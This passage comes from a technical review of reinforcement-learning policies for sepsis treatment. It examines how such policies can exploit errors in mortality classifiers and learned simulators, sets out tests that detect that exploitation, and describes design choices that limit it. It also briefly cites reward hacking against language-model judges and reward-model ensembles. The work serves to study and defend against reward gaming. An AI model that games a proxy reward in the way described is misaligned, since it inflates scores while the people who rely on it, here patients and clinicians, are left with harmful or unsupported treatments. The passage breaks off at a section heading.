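Peng and colleagues' evaluation has this weakness because the correction step in their doubly robust estimate compares one prediction with another. Severity scores cause a similar problem. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which presents a system that plans sepsis treatment using simulated patients, applies a form of WIS to the fall in SOFA score and includes no term for death. Since SOFA assigns points for vasopressor doses, a policy can improve its score by lowering the dose, whether or not the patient gets better.

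A mortality classifier can still be useful in a doubly robust estimate if it helps form the prediction Q̂ and r remains the real outcome. The correction uses the difference between prediction and outcome, so it can remove the classifier's errors wherever enough past patients received the treatment the new policy would choose.

### From records to the bedside

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) shows what a careful analysis of records can achieve. Vasopressin is a second drug that clinicians can add when the vasopressor norepinephrine is not enough. The researchers trained a policy that makes one decision every hour, whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

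The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with 31% for their clinicians, and would have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Its return, estimated by WIS, was 31 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combines deaths with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose. Adding a second vasopressor tends to improve blood pressure and reduce the need for norepinephrine whether or not it saves lives, although the policy also scored higher on deaths alone. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the policy.

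However, the result is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour windows or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement and mortality by a risk ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors treated it, and a link of that size seems quite possible. Agreement with the policy was also associated with 53% lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy. Vasopressin may protect the kidneys, as the researchers suggest, but such a large effect from the timing of one drug could also be a sign of confounding.

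Exact matches were rare even with only two actions. Among 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, 338 (14%) received it in the hour the policy chose. Kalimouttou and colleagues had not tested the policy on new patients as they were treated, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

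*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends both fluid and vasopressor doses. According to Riachi and colleagues, its developers trained 500 candidate policies and kept the one whose WIS estimate had the highest lower confidence limit. Using the lower limit penalises uncertain estimates, but the optimizer's curse still applies. If all the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would be too high by about three standard errors, and even its lower limit would usually exceed the true value. A fair test therefore requires patients whose records were not used to choose the policy.

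Researchers have since moved the AI Clinician closer to bedside use in stages. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented the AI Clinician's dose suggestions to intensive care doctors in 24 patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the data of six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They were shown AI recommendations, some safe and some unsafe.

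Such experiments can show whether doctors would stop a dangerous recommendation, but not whether following the other recommendations would save lives. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also acknowledges that sepsis has no agreed correct dose. The study's designers chose unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and independent specialists confirmed them. By that standard, a better new treatment might also count as unsafe, and doctors who reject everything unusual would reject beneficial recommendations along with dangerous ones.

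The next stage used real patients' data without affecting their care. In Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a "passive evaluation", off-duty doctors reviewed the system's output on batches of patient data. Its successor, *AI Clinician XP2*, is an observational feasibility study designed to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. It has an expected 64 participants, including the doctors, and its registry entry still listed it as not yet enrolling in early 2026. The entry describes a large randomised trial to measure whether patients do better as a future step. Neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin policy had evidence from such a trial at the time of these reports, though later studies or tests of other learned policies may exist.

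A trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without a policy's recommendations would avoid the main problems with evaluating the policy from past records. Unrecorded differences in severity would balance out between the groups on average. The results would include every patient in the policy group, however unusual the treatment, and could include deaths after the intensive care record ends. The trial would also measure the policy's effect as doctors use it, including when they ignore its recommendations.

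Detecting a small benefit would require a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 13%, researchers would need about 9,400 patients, six times as many as in CLOVERS. The larger effects claimed for some learned policies would be much easier to confirm. If PosNegDM really reduced mortality from 9.6% to 2.6%, a trial with about 360 patients would have the same chance of detecting it.

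## Which tests can reveal that the classifier was exploited?

A randomised trial would show whether a policy saves lives, but a high predicted survival rate is a poor reason to start one if the prediction may be wrong. Researchers can first look for exploitation using the models and records they already have. Each of the six tests below detects some kinds of exploitation and misses others. A simulator with known survival probabilities allows a more direct check of the training method, but not of the treatments.

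### Score the policy with other classifiers

The first test is to evaluate the policy with a second mortality classifier that was not used to train the policy. This classifier should be trained on different patients, use different measurements and be a different type of model, such as decision trees instead of a neural network. If the reward classifier predicts 3% mortality under the policy and the second predicts 9%, most of the apparent benefit probably comes from errors specific to the reward classifier.

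The test works only to the extent that the two classifiers make different errors. In the earlier example, all 25 treatments carried a 10% risk of death, and choosing the one with the lowest prediction made the risk appear to be 4%. If the second classifier's errors are equally large, its predictions for the chosen treatments depend on how much of the error variance the two classifiers share.

| Error variance in common | Risk according to training classifier | Risk according to second classifier |
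|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

At 80%, the classifiers nearly agree, which a researcher could easily mistake for confirmation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of judges, whose disagreement reflects each judge's own errors but gives no information about an error they all make.

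Experiments with language models show that shared errors are common. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, but still failed when all members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined score of several judges improved at mathematics problems and then got worse, while the combined score kept rising.

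Classifiers trained on the same hospital records also share confounding. In the earlier example of 5,000 patients, those who received a vasopressor died more often because they were sicker. Any accurate model without a measure of severity will learn this pattern, whatever its type and whichever half of the patients it is trained on, and will rate giving nobody a vasopressor as the best policy. Records from another hospital help only if clinicians there choose treatments differently, but clinicians in most hospitals give vasopressors mainly to the sickest patients.

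*EHR-MPC* applies a weak form of this test. Its system plans treatment with a learned patient simulator, so the plans could exploit the simulator's errors. The researchers therefore planned with a copy of the simulator saved after 40% of training and evaluated the plans with a later copy. The system still outperformed the clinicians' policy, and the researchers concluded that this "rules out the concern" that it was merely exploiting a shared model. But the two copies share their design, training records and first 40% of training, so they probably share most of their errors.

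### Replace the treatments with random ones

The second test keeps the state predictor and the classifier but replaces the policy's treatments with random ones. If predicted survival hardly changes, the policy's choices did not produce it. PosNegDM's low predicted mortality without the action loss suggests the same, but that experiment retrained the whole model, whereas replacing only the treatments isolates their effect. For PosNegDM, the test would replace the treatment in the current window, because the forecast in the published algorithm depends on it.

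A model may predict the same survival under the learned policy and random treatment even if the policy has not exploited the classifier, because the choice among ordinary treatments may matter little. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) reports that 78% of patients in its simulator survive under random treatment, the same as under an estimate of the clinicians' policy. Suppose 90% of the patients in a set of records survived. If the model predicts 90% survival under both the learned policy and random treatment, the policy may be no better than random. If it predicts 97% under both, its predictions are too high.

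A large change in predicted mortality is not reassuring either, because the model may have learned the wrong treatment effects. *EHR-MPC* inserted between one and 20 doses of a drug into the simulated records of severely ill patients, then read the predicted mortality from a frozen part of the model.

| Doses inserted | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroid | 38% | 41% | 37% | 12% |
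| Vasopressor | 49% | 58% | 73% | 52% |
| Antibiotic | 44% | 44% | 41% | 50% |

The predictions respond to treatment, but the responses are hard to believe. The rise in predicted mortality from 49% to 73% with more vasopressor looks like confounding by severity. The classifier also predicts that a higher corticosteroid dose could prevent two thirds of deaths. If that were true, it would be strange for researchers to still disagree, after more than 60 trials, about which patients benefit. When set to minimise predicted mortality, the system recommended more steroids than clinicians gave. The researchers point out that this fits trial evidence of a benefit, but the system may also have been exploiting the implausible dose response.

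### Compare forecasts with what happened next

The third test compares the forecast with the recorded state in every window where the policy and the clinician choose the same treatment, since the record shows what happened after that treatment. The direction of the errors matters more than their size. If training has pushed the forecaster towards healthy values, it will, on average, predict lactate too low and, in patients with low blood pressure, pressure too high. An unbiased forecaster's errors average zero for each measurement.

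The usual mean squared error can hide a bias toward forecasting healthier patients. If the error is 0.50 without a shift, making every forecast a quarter of a standard deviation too healthy raises it only to about 0.56. In the simplified classifier described earlier, the same shift lowers the predicted risk of death from 10% to 3.2%.

PosNegDM would suit this test well because its choices matched the clinicians' in 94.6% of survivors' windows, which gives up to 50,000 comparisons. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, even 5,000 independent comparisons would measure the average shift to within about 0.03. Tamboli and colleagues do not report such a comparison, although predicted mortality rose when they gave more weight to accurate forecasts. Windows from patients who died would be the most informative, because the survival loss pulls their forecasts away from what happened. Repeating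 the test on the version trained without the survival loss would show how much of any shift comes from the classifier.

However, this test covers only windows in which the policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians. Any lives the policy saves must come from the other windows, where the records do not show what would have happened under its choice. A model that predicts outcomes accurately for the clinicians' treatments can still be wrong about all the alternatives.

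### Run the clinicians' care through the same evaluation

The fourth test applies the whole evaluation procedure to the care that patients received. First, the classifier and the counting rule score the recorded states. Next, the state predictor forecasts each patient's course from the clinicians' treatments, and the same classifier and rule score the forecasts. For PosNegDM's test set, both results should be close to the real death rate of 9.6%.

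If the first figure is right and the second is much lower, the forecasts are too optimistic. If the first figure is wrong, the classifier or the counting rule is at fault, and the figures for every policy are suspect.

A procedure that missed 280 of the 563 deaths and counted 280 survivors as dead would still return the correct death rate of 9.6%, because the errors cancel. Researchers should therefore report results separately for patients who died and patients who survived. They should also compare outcomes other than survival, such as length of stay. In Choudhary and colleagues' simulator, survival under the estimated clinicians' policy is 78%, against 77% in the records, but the average stay is 9.2 windows instead of 13.3. *Sepsis World Model* (2019) describes a similar check that replays physicians' recorded treatments in another learned simulator and compares the resulting stays and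 rewards with the real ones.

Passing this test shows that the procedure works for ordinary care. The procedure may still fail for a policy whose training favoured treatments or forecasts that the classifier scores too favourably.

### Follow an independent measure during training

The fifth test evaluates copies of the policy saved throughout training, because exploitation can develop gradually. Early gains are often real, so a single early check could miss the problem. For each copy, researchers calculate predicted survival and a measure that training did not use. The warning sign is predicted survival that keeps rising after the other measure has levelled off or started to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps and found this pattern with a weak judge.

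A good independent measure is hard to find for sepsis. A second classifier may share the first one's errors. An off-policy estimate based on recorded deaths is better, but its margin of error is about one percentage point even for a policy that agrees with clinicians as often as PosNegDM does. The average forecast error from the third test would be easier to compute and more precise, though it measures only whether forecasts are becoming too optimistic.

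Xu and colleagues leave mortality out of their reward and use it to judge candidate reward functions. This keeps a real outcome available as a check, but using mortality to choose a reward function makes that check less independent. The same happens when researchers use a measure to decide when to stop training. The final evaluation therefore needs new patients.

### Ask clinicians about the largest departures

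In the sixth test, intensive care doctors review the cases where the policy differs most from usual practice, starting with those where the classifier predicts the greatest benefit. A recurring recommendation that makes no medical sense, such as withholding vasopressors from patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, would suggest that the policy is exploiting the classifier.

The doctors should see a patient's whole sequence of doses, because each dose could seem reasonable on its own. Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm, and a policy that looks only at the current state may make many such changes.

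Reviewers may also object to a treatment just because it is unusual. To check for this, researchers can mix equally rare decisions by clinicians with the policy's, without revealing who made them. If reviewers reject the policy's decisions and the clinicians' decisions equally often, their objections are weak evidence against the policy.

Reviewing only treatments would probably miss most of the problem in PosNegDM, because its treatments rarely differ from those that survivors received. Doctors should therefore review its forecasts too. For example, they could judge whether a patient with a lactate of 9 mmol per litre is likely to be almost normal four hours later.

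### A simulator with known survival

In a simulator, researchers can calculate a policy's true survival rate because the simulator's rules determine who lives. ICU-Sepsis is a simulator that sorts patients into 716 conditions. Its reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's expected return is its survival probability. The best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.5%, about ten percentage points above both random treatment and the estimated clinicians' policy.

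Random treatment does so well because Choudhary and colleagues' simulator gives rare treatments the average effect of the more common ones. A treatment counts as rare if clinicians gave it fewer than about 20 times in some condition. A random policy therefore chooses only among treatments that clinicians often gave. This also limits what the simulator can reveal about exploitation, because a classifier's errors are likely to be largest after rare treatments.

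The simulator would still allow a direct test of a frozen classifier, in four steps:

1. Simulate 20,000 patients under the estimated clinicians' policy, recording the 47 measurements that describe each condition.
2. Train a mortality classifier on these records, test it on held-out patients and freeze it.
3. Train a policy on the same records to maximise predicted survival after six windows, counting patients who have already died as zero.
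4. At regular intervals, calculate the true survival of patients who receive six windows of the policy followed by the clinicians' care, and compare it with the prediction.

The last step needs the true survival probability V(s) of a patient in condition s under the clinicians' policy b. It satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a b(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where p(s′|s, a) is the simulator's probability that treatment a leads from condition s to condition s′, and V is 1 for survival and 0 for death. A computer can solve these equations exactly, which gives the classifier's error in every condition. If the policy exploits the classifier, it will bring more patients into conditions with overestimated survival.

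Suppose predicted survival rises from 78% to 92% during training, while true survival rises from 78% to 80%. Then 12 of the 14 points of predicted gain are error. Even without knowing true survival, we could tell that the 92% prediction is wrong, because no policy in this simulator can exceed 87.5% survival.

Poor true survival could also mean that the policy learned badly. Five standard algorithms trained on the simulator's real outcomes reached survival rates between 79% and 86% after hundreds of thousands of simulated patients. The experiment therefore needs a second policy, trained the same way but rewarded with the exact V instead of the classifier's prediction. If that policy does much better, the classifier's errors caused the first policy's poor survival.

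This basic version has no confounding, because the learner has access to everything that the simulated clinicians act on. Researchers could add confounding by hiding some of the measurements from the learner. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses another sepsis simulator with built-in confounding, where a hidden diabetes indicator affects both treatment and prognosis, but survival can still be calculated exactly.

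Nobody appears to have published this experiment with a frozen mortality classifier, but several studies include parts of it. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) predicts a policy's long-term results from short-term data in a sepsis simulator and compares the predictions with the true results, but does not train a policy on them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns from preferences in a sepsis simulator with a known true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closest to showing exploitation in medicine. In a diabetes simulator, policies trained to reduce the cost of insulin did worse on patient health than the policy they started from, even though the cost and health rewards were correlated at first. However, people wrote that faulty reward by hand, whereas a mortality classifier learns its errors from data.

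### What COOL-MC verified

Gross used COOL-MC to examine a neural network trained in ICU-Sepsis. COOL-MC calculates a policy's properties exactly instead of estimating them from simulated patients. The network's survival rate was 87.51%, the highest possible. This was almost guaranteed, because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy and then, during further training, used a filter that replaced any worse choice with an optimal one.

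The tool also calculated how patients reach that outcome. Under this policy, 21.6% survive without ever receiving fluid or a vasopressor, 54.1% at some point get the highest fluid level with no vasopressor, and 10.3% at some point get the highest level of both. Researchers could use the same method to calculate how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure.

Gross also found that, under any policy, at least 5.0% of the simulated patients die without ever entering a condition in the top quarter of SOFA scores. A classifier that relied mainly on SOFA would probably miss many of these deaths.

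Gross did not train the network against a mortality classifier, so the study does not test for exploitation. The network relied heavily on the previous fluid dose, but the perfect survival rate did not reveal this. The calculations are exact for the ICU-Sepsis simulator, but they cannot correct errors in how it represents real patients.

### What a learned simulator can certify

Many studies test policies in simulators that they train themselves. *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecaster to predict a patient's next state and the change in SAPS-II, a severity score on which higher is worse, and uses it to improve the policy. For each recorded decision, the forecaster compares the policy's suggested dose and doses close to the clinician's. If the best option with a sufficiently certain prediction has a lower predicted SAPS-II than the clinician's dose, the policy learns to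 choose it.

After further training, the same forecaster evaluates the policy. It predicts the patient's next state, the policy chooses a treatment for that state, and the cycle repeats for five or ten windows. The score is the total predicted fall in SAPS-II. Over ten windows on MIMIC-III, ClinSDT scored 8.75, compared with 2.94 for the best of five other methods. On MIMIC-IV, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.10.

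Each method had its own forecaster, so a higher score could come from a better policy or a more optimistic forecaster. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the scores are not observed improvements or causal effects of treatment. The second stage of training raised the ten-window score of all six methods, but it changed both the policy and the forecaster, so either could explain the rise. Scoring every policy with one forecaster, trained on patients that no method had used, would help separate their effects.

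ClinSDT's scores for the least severely ill patients on MIMIC-III are a warning sign. They were −1.43 after five windows and 10.77 after ten. If both figures describe the same patients, the forecaster predicted a slight worsening over the first 20 hours and then a 12-point improvement over the next 20, which is almost half the gap between the least and most severe starting scores in the MIMIC-III test group. Forecasting errors that build up from window to window could easily produce such a jump.

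Similarity to clinicians' dosing doesn't rule out that a policy exploited the classifier. The spread of ClinSDT's doses is almost identical to that of the clinicians' doses, but assigning the clinicians' doses to patients at random would produce the same spread.

A learned simulator can therefore show whether a policy works under the patterns the simulator has learned. It cannot establish that patients would benefit, particularly if the policy was trained using it.

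In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) separate training from testing more carefully. They built 770 simulators from MIMIC-III, each fitted to one patient's record, and kept 70 for testing. With treatment at fixed intervals, policies trained on other patients' data produced an average final SOFA score of 7.34, or 6.61 if those patients were similar to the test patient. Policies trained on the test patient's own simulator reached 5.63. This last gain may come from personalised treatment, but it may also come from exploiting errors in the simulator that provides the score.

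Testing on another patient's simulator removes that advantage, but the simulators must also be accurate. For one held-out patient, the model trained on the whole population had a normalised squared error of 0.846 over 130 hours. If Wang and colleagues normalised in the usual way, always forecasting the patient's average values would give an error of 1. The model fitted to the patient's own record had an error of 0.314, but this was measured on the same data used to fit it.

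## Which design choices limit the exploitation?

Researchers can run these tests only after training a policy, but they can also design the training to make the classifier's errors harder to exploit. The table lists six ways to do this and shows whether researchers have used each to train a policy on sepsis records.

| Design choice | Main error it limits | Used on sepsis records? |
|---|---|---|
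| Keep real deaths in the objective | Better readings that hide harm | Yes |
| Allow only treatments with support | Wrong predictions for rare treatments | Yes |
| Penalise uncertain predictions | Wrong predictions where data are sparse | Yes |
| Freeze the state predictor | Forecasts that drift towards healthy values | Yes, with a different reward |
| Update the classifier on new states | Errors in states that the policy makes more common | No |
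| Limit the optimisation | Any error that training would otherwise find | Yes, with a different scoring model |

None of the sepsis studies could compare predicted survival with actual survival under the new policy, so the evidence that these choices reduce exploitation is indirect. Confounding by severity is the hardest error to limit because it affects common treatments as well as rare ones.

### Keep real deaths in the objective

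If the reward depends only on predicted risk, a policy can score higher by improving patients' readings even when more of them die. Adding the recorded outcome to the reward penalizes every death, whatever the classifier predicted. Designers can do this with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, or with the simpler sum of outcome and falls in predicted risk that Liu and colleagues used. The drug 546C88 raised blood pressure in septic shock, but in its trial about ten more patients per 100 died on the drug than on placebo. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, such a drug would score better than placebo only if it lowered the average final predicted risk by more than 20 percentage points.

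This protection depends on records of patients who received the harmful treatment. It doesn't remove confounding. In the earlier example of 5,000 patients, withholding vasopressors from everyone looked best even though the learner used real deaths. It also can't correct PosNegDM's forecasts, because they have no recorded outcomes.

Relying on real outcomes makes the signal noisier. PosNegDM's training set contains only 1,319 deaths, and a design that relies more on them gains less from having a prediction in every window. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on predicted risk alone, so their results can't show how much the real outcome limited exploitation.

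### Allow only treatments with support

Classifiers and state predictors are most likely to be badly wrong about treatments that few similar patients received. Peng and colleagues therefore restricted their deep-learning policy to actions that physicians had chosen at least 1% of the time in similar states. For each patient state, they calculated how often physicians had chosen each of the 25 actions in the 300 most similar states in the training records. They set the policy's probability to zero for rarer actions and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

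One per cent of 300 cases is only three. If 12% of patients die, the chance that three unrelated patients all survive is 0.88³, or 68%, so a treatment that barely meets the threshold will often show no deaths by chance. A higher threshold removes more of these errors but also more treatments. At 10%, at most ten of the 25 actions can remain. With any threshold, the policy can't discover a good treatment that clinicians almost never use.

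The rule also doesn't limit how often a policy repeats a rare choice. If clinicians give the maximum dose to 1% of similar patients, the policy may give it to all of them, over many consecutive windows. Patients could then reach states that no recorded patient was in, even though each decision had support in the data.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, limit the states as well. They train a model called a guardian to recognise combinations of state and treatment that lie outside the records. Training then accepts only policies that rarely lead to such combinations over a whole simulated stay. The reward is the inverse of the SOFA score, not the output of a mortality classifier. They used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III to train several policies with and without the guardian. The table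 shows how often three of them agreed with clinicians. TRPO and CPO both trained their policies on simulated patients, and CPO also had to keep blood oxygen and urine output above set limits.

| Training method | Agreement without guardian | Agreement with guardian |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| TRPO | 0.004% | 57.1% |
| CPO | 0.004% | 54.9% |

Without the guardian, the two policies trained on simulated patients almost never agreed with clinicians. On a measure of how abruptly the fluid dose changed, TRPO scored 258 times the clinicians' level and CPO scored 76 times. This is strong evidence that a policy trained against a learned simulator can drift far from real practice without a support limit, and that such a limit prevents much of the drift.

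However, the guardian did not make the survival estimates believable. The guarded CPO policy had an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for standard care. This projected 78% reduction is far larger than anything the large fluid trials suggest. Yan and colleagues argue that the simulator is reliable within the support of the data. That may be true for errors caused by having too few patients, but confounding can bias an estimated treatment effect however many patients received the treatment.

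A softer limit lowers the reward gradually. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty based on how far a combination of state and treatment lies from its nearest neighbours in the records. Calculating the penalties before training adds almost nothing to the training time. On MIMIC-III sepsis records, the standard method ended up copying clinicians, but adding the penalty led it to choose different treatments. Wanjari calls this active policy improvement, though no patient received the new treatments.

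### Penalise uncertain predictions

Another option is to allow every treatment but lower the score of those with uncertain effects. A well-known method of this kind is MOPO, which trains a policy in simulators learned from past records. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) gives its formula:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward for treatment a in state s, u is the uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO trains several simulators and sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. With several mortality classifiers, u could be the standard deviation of their predictions, as in this invented example with λ = 1.

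| Treatment | Survival predicted by three classifiers | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88%, 90%, 92% | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| B | 86%, 92%, 98% | 92 | 6 | 86 |

Treatment B has the higher average, but A scores higher after the penalty. With λ = 0.25, B would score higher, at 90.5 to 89.5. The choice of λ can therefore determine the treatment, and λ is hard to set well without true outcomes to check it against.

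Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, work out what the penalty has to achieve. Their uncertainty term, Γ, is an upper limit on the error in the predicted distribution of next states, and it must hold with high probability. If the penalty is a large enough multiple of Γ, the penalised score is unlikely to exceed the true expected reward, so a treatment can't win just because the simulator overestimates its effect. For a linear simulator, they use

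Γ = min{2, 2C√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)}

where φ is a list of numbers describing the patient's history and the treatment, Λ sums up the same descriptions over all the records, and C is a constant. In the simplest case, each combination of patient type and treatment has its own entry in φ. Γ is then about 2C/√n, where n is the number of patients with that combination, so a combination with 100 times as many patients gets a tenth of the penalty. The cap of 2 is the largest possible distance between two probability distributions on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use. They report that POLAR outperformed other methods on simulated data and on MIMIC-III, where they had to estimate its value from the records.

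The penalty can make a policy too cautious or fail to make it cautious where it should be. According to the chemotherapy paper, MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain expert decisions. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares MOPO with other methods on MIMIC-III sepsis records. MOPO scored below the paper's own method, and all the learned policies scored well above random treatment. These scores are simulated returns, so they can't show whether the penalty stopped the policy from exploiting a simulator.

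A penalty may also hold the policy back most with the sickest patients. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, trained 25 networks on different random samples of sepsis patients and measured how much their predictions differed. The differences grew as patients approached death, partly because such states are rare and patients deteriorate in many different ways. The researchers rank treatments by

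β × (scaled expected return) + (1 − β) × (probability that clinicians choose it) − λ × (uncertainty)

A low β keeps the choice close to clinical practice, and a high λ avoids treatments on which the networks disagree.

### Why several models can agree and be wrong

Disagreement between classifiers reveals only the errors they don't share. If all three classifiers in the example overestimate survival after treatment B by ten points, their standard deviation is still 6, so the penalty doesn't change.

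Nanayakkara and colleagues' study contains a probable case of such a shared error. Their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Voting versions, which recommended the drug only if a set share of the networks agreed, gave similar results. The researchers point out that some families decide, after talking to the physician, to stop intensive treatment, and that the training data did not include these decisions. When clinicians withdrew vasopressors for this reason and the patient died, the missing information could make withholding the drug look more dangerous than it is, and a vote among the networks would not reveal the mistake.

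Liu and colleagues describe the same limit for their method, which relearned the treatment values from 100 random resamples of the patients. Resampling can show that a value rests on few observations, but it can't detect bias in the records themselves. The formula in *POLAR* has this limit too. As n grows, Γ shrinks towards zero, but the error from confounding stays the same. The penalty is therefore smallest for common treatments, even though confounding may make the model's estimates for them wrong.

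### Freeze the state predictor too

In PosNegDM, the survival loss can change the forecasts directly. A designer can close this route by training the state predictor first, on recorded patients only, and then freezing it along with the classifier. After that, the policy can raise its score only by choosing different treatments. For one window, it would maximise

J(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) × m(f(s, a))

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing treatment a, f is the frozen state predictor and m is the classifier's predicted survival. The program runs the predictor and the classifier once for each of the 25 actions, so it can calculate exactly how J changes with each probability. If predicted survival is 90% after treatment A and 80% after B, moving ten percentage points of probability from B to A raises J by one point.

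This differs from Tamboli and colleagues' published algorithm in that the state predictor no longer shares layers with the policy and the forecast depends on the treatment the policy is choosing.

Freezing the predictor stops training from adding new errors to its forecasts, but the existing errors remain and may become more dangerous. In PosNegDM, the survival loss barely changed the treatment of survivors. With a frozen predictor, the same feedback would change only the treatments, so any treatment effect the predictor had learned wrongly would shape the recommendations. The design therefore also needs either a penalty for uncertainty or a limit that keeps the policy to treatments well represented in the training data. The review *Medical world models* likewise concludes that policies learned in a simulator need limits based on uncertainty and clinical plausibility, as well as validation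 on new patients.

In their 2018 follow-up, Raghu and colleagues trained a sepsis state predictor before the policy, although their reward came from severity scores and the final outcome. They compared four types of predictor and chose an ordinary neural network, even though a recurrent network had a lower mean squared error (0.122 against 0.171), because the recurrent network's forecasts were poor in the early windows of treatment.

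Even the chosen network's forecasts got worse the further ahead it predicted, and the policy trained on simulations of ten windows, or 40 hours. Shorter simulations give errors less time to build up, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOPO achieves its best results with short simulations. But a short simulation ends long before most outcomes, so the design depends more on whatever model scores the last state.

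The state predictor was also less accurate for the least and most severely ill patients. When Raghu and colleagues used the clinicians' policy for those patients, the estimated value rose from 10.8 to 12.1 on a weighted estimate and from 11.5 to 12.8 on a doubly robust one. The clinicians' policy alone scored 10.2 and 9.87 on the same estimates. This suggests that it helps to use a learned policy only where its state predictor is accurate. But a third estimate put all five combinations they tried between 9.33 and 9.36, so the evidence is weak. They also had no jointly trained predictor for comparison, so the study can't show how much optimism separate training prevents.

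### Update the classifier on new states

As training changes the policy, the policy reaches states that were rare in the classifier's training data. If researchers could observe patients' outcomes in those states, they could add those outcomes to the data and retrain the classifier.

Researchers who have only past records can't label the new states with real outcomes, because those states exist only as forecasts. Suppose a patient received fluid and died, and the policy would have given a vasopressor instead. Labelling the forecast state "died" would assign the outcome of the fluid to the vasopressor. If the researchers used the classifier's own prediction as the label, retraining on it would add no new information.

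Researchers can make a weaker update by retraining the classifier with more weight on recorded patients whose states resemble those the policy produces. This should improve the classifier's accuracy in those states if the records contain enough such patients, but it can't help with states that no recorded patient was in.

Fully updating the classifier requires data from patients treated under the new policy. As Liu and colleagues point out, such data can correct the value of a treatment that the policy wrongly favours. If doctors followed the policy's recommendations, treatment would depend only on recorded measurements, which would also remove much of the confounding. But estimating a 10% death rate to within three percentage points takes about 400 patients for each group of similar states, and those patients would be exposed to any error that the policy was exploiting. Researchers have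 not yet updated a sepsis mortality classifier this way.

### Repairing a faulty reward

Human judgment can replace some of the missing outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person wrote and train a policy on it. They then generate trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, and a judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. From these choices, a network learns a correction g:

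new reward = old reward + g(s, a, s′)

Training keeps the correction g close to zero for trajectory pairs that the old reward already ranks correctly. For other pairs, it mostly lowers the reward of the worse trajectory instead of raising the reward of the better one, because exploited rewards are usually too high. The researchers then train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

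One of their four tests uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy decides how much insulin to give. As in the diabetes example from *Correlated Proxies*, the original reward favours low costs over the patient's health. With the repaired reward, the policy did better than the reference policy, which was cloned from a few expert demonstrations. Across all four tests, the final results matched or beat those of every other method the researchers tried.

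Training on the repaired glucose reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the true results worse. The comparisons had covered only the behavior of earlier policies, so longer training probably led the policy to new behavior that the reward still scored incorrectly.

The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the simulator's true reward, because asking experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. Nobody appears to have tried the method on sepsis, where the new trajectories would have to come from a learned patient simulator. Doctors could reject a forecast that looked medically impossible, but they couldn't know whether a plausible one would come true.

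### Limit how hard the policy optimises

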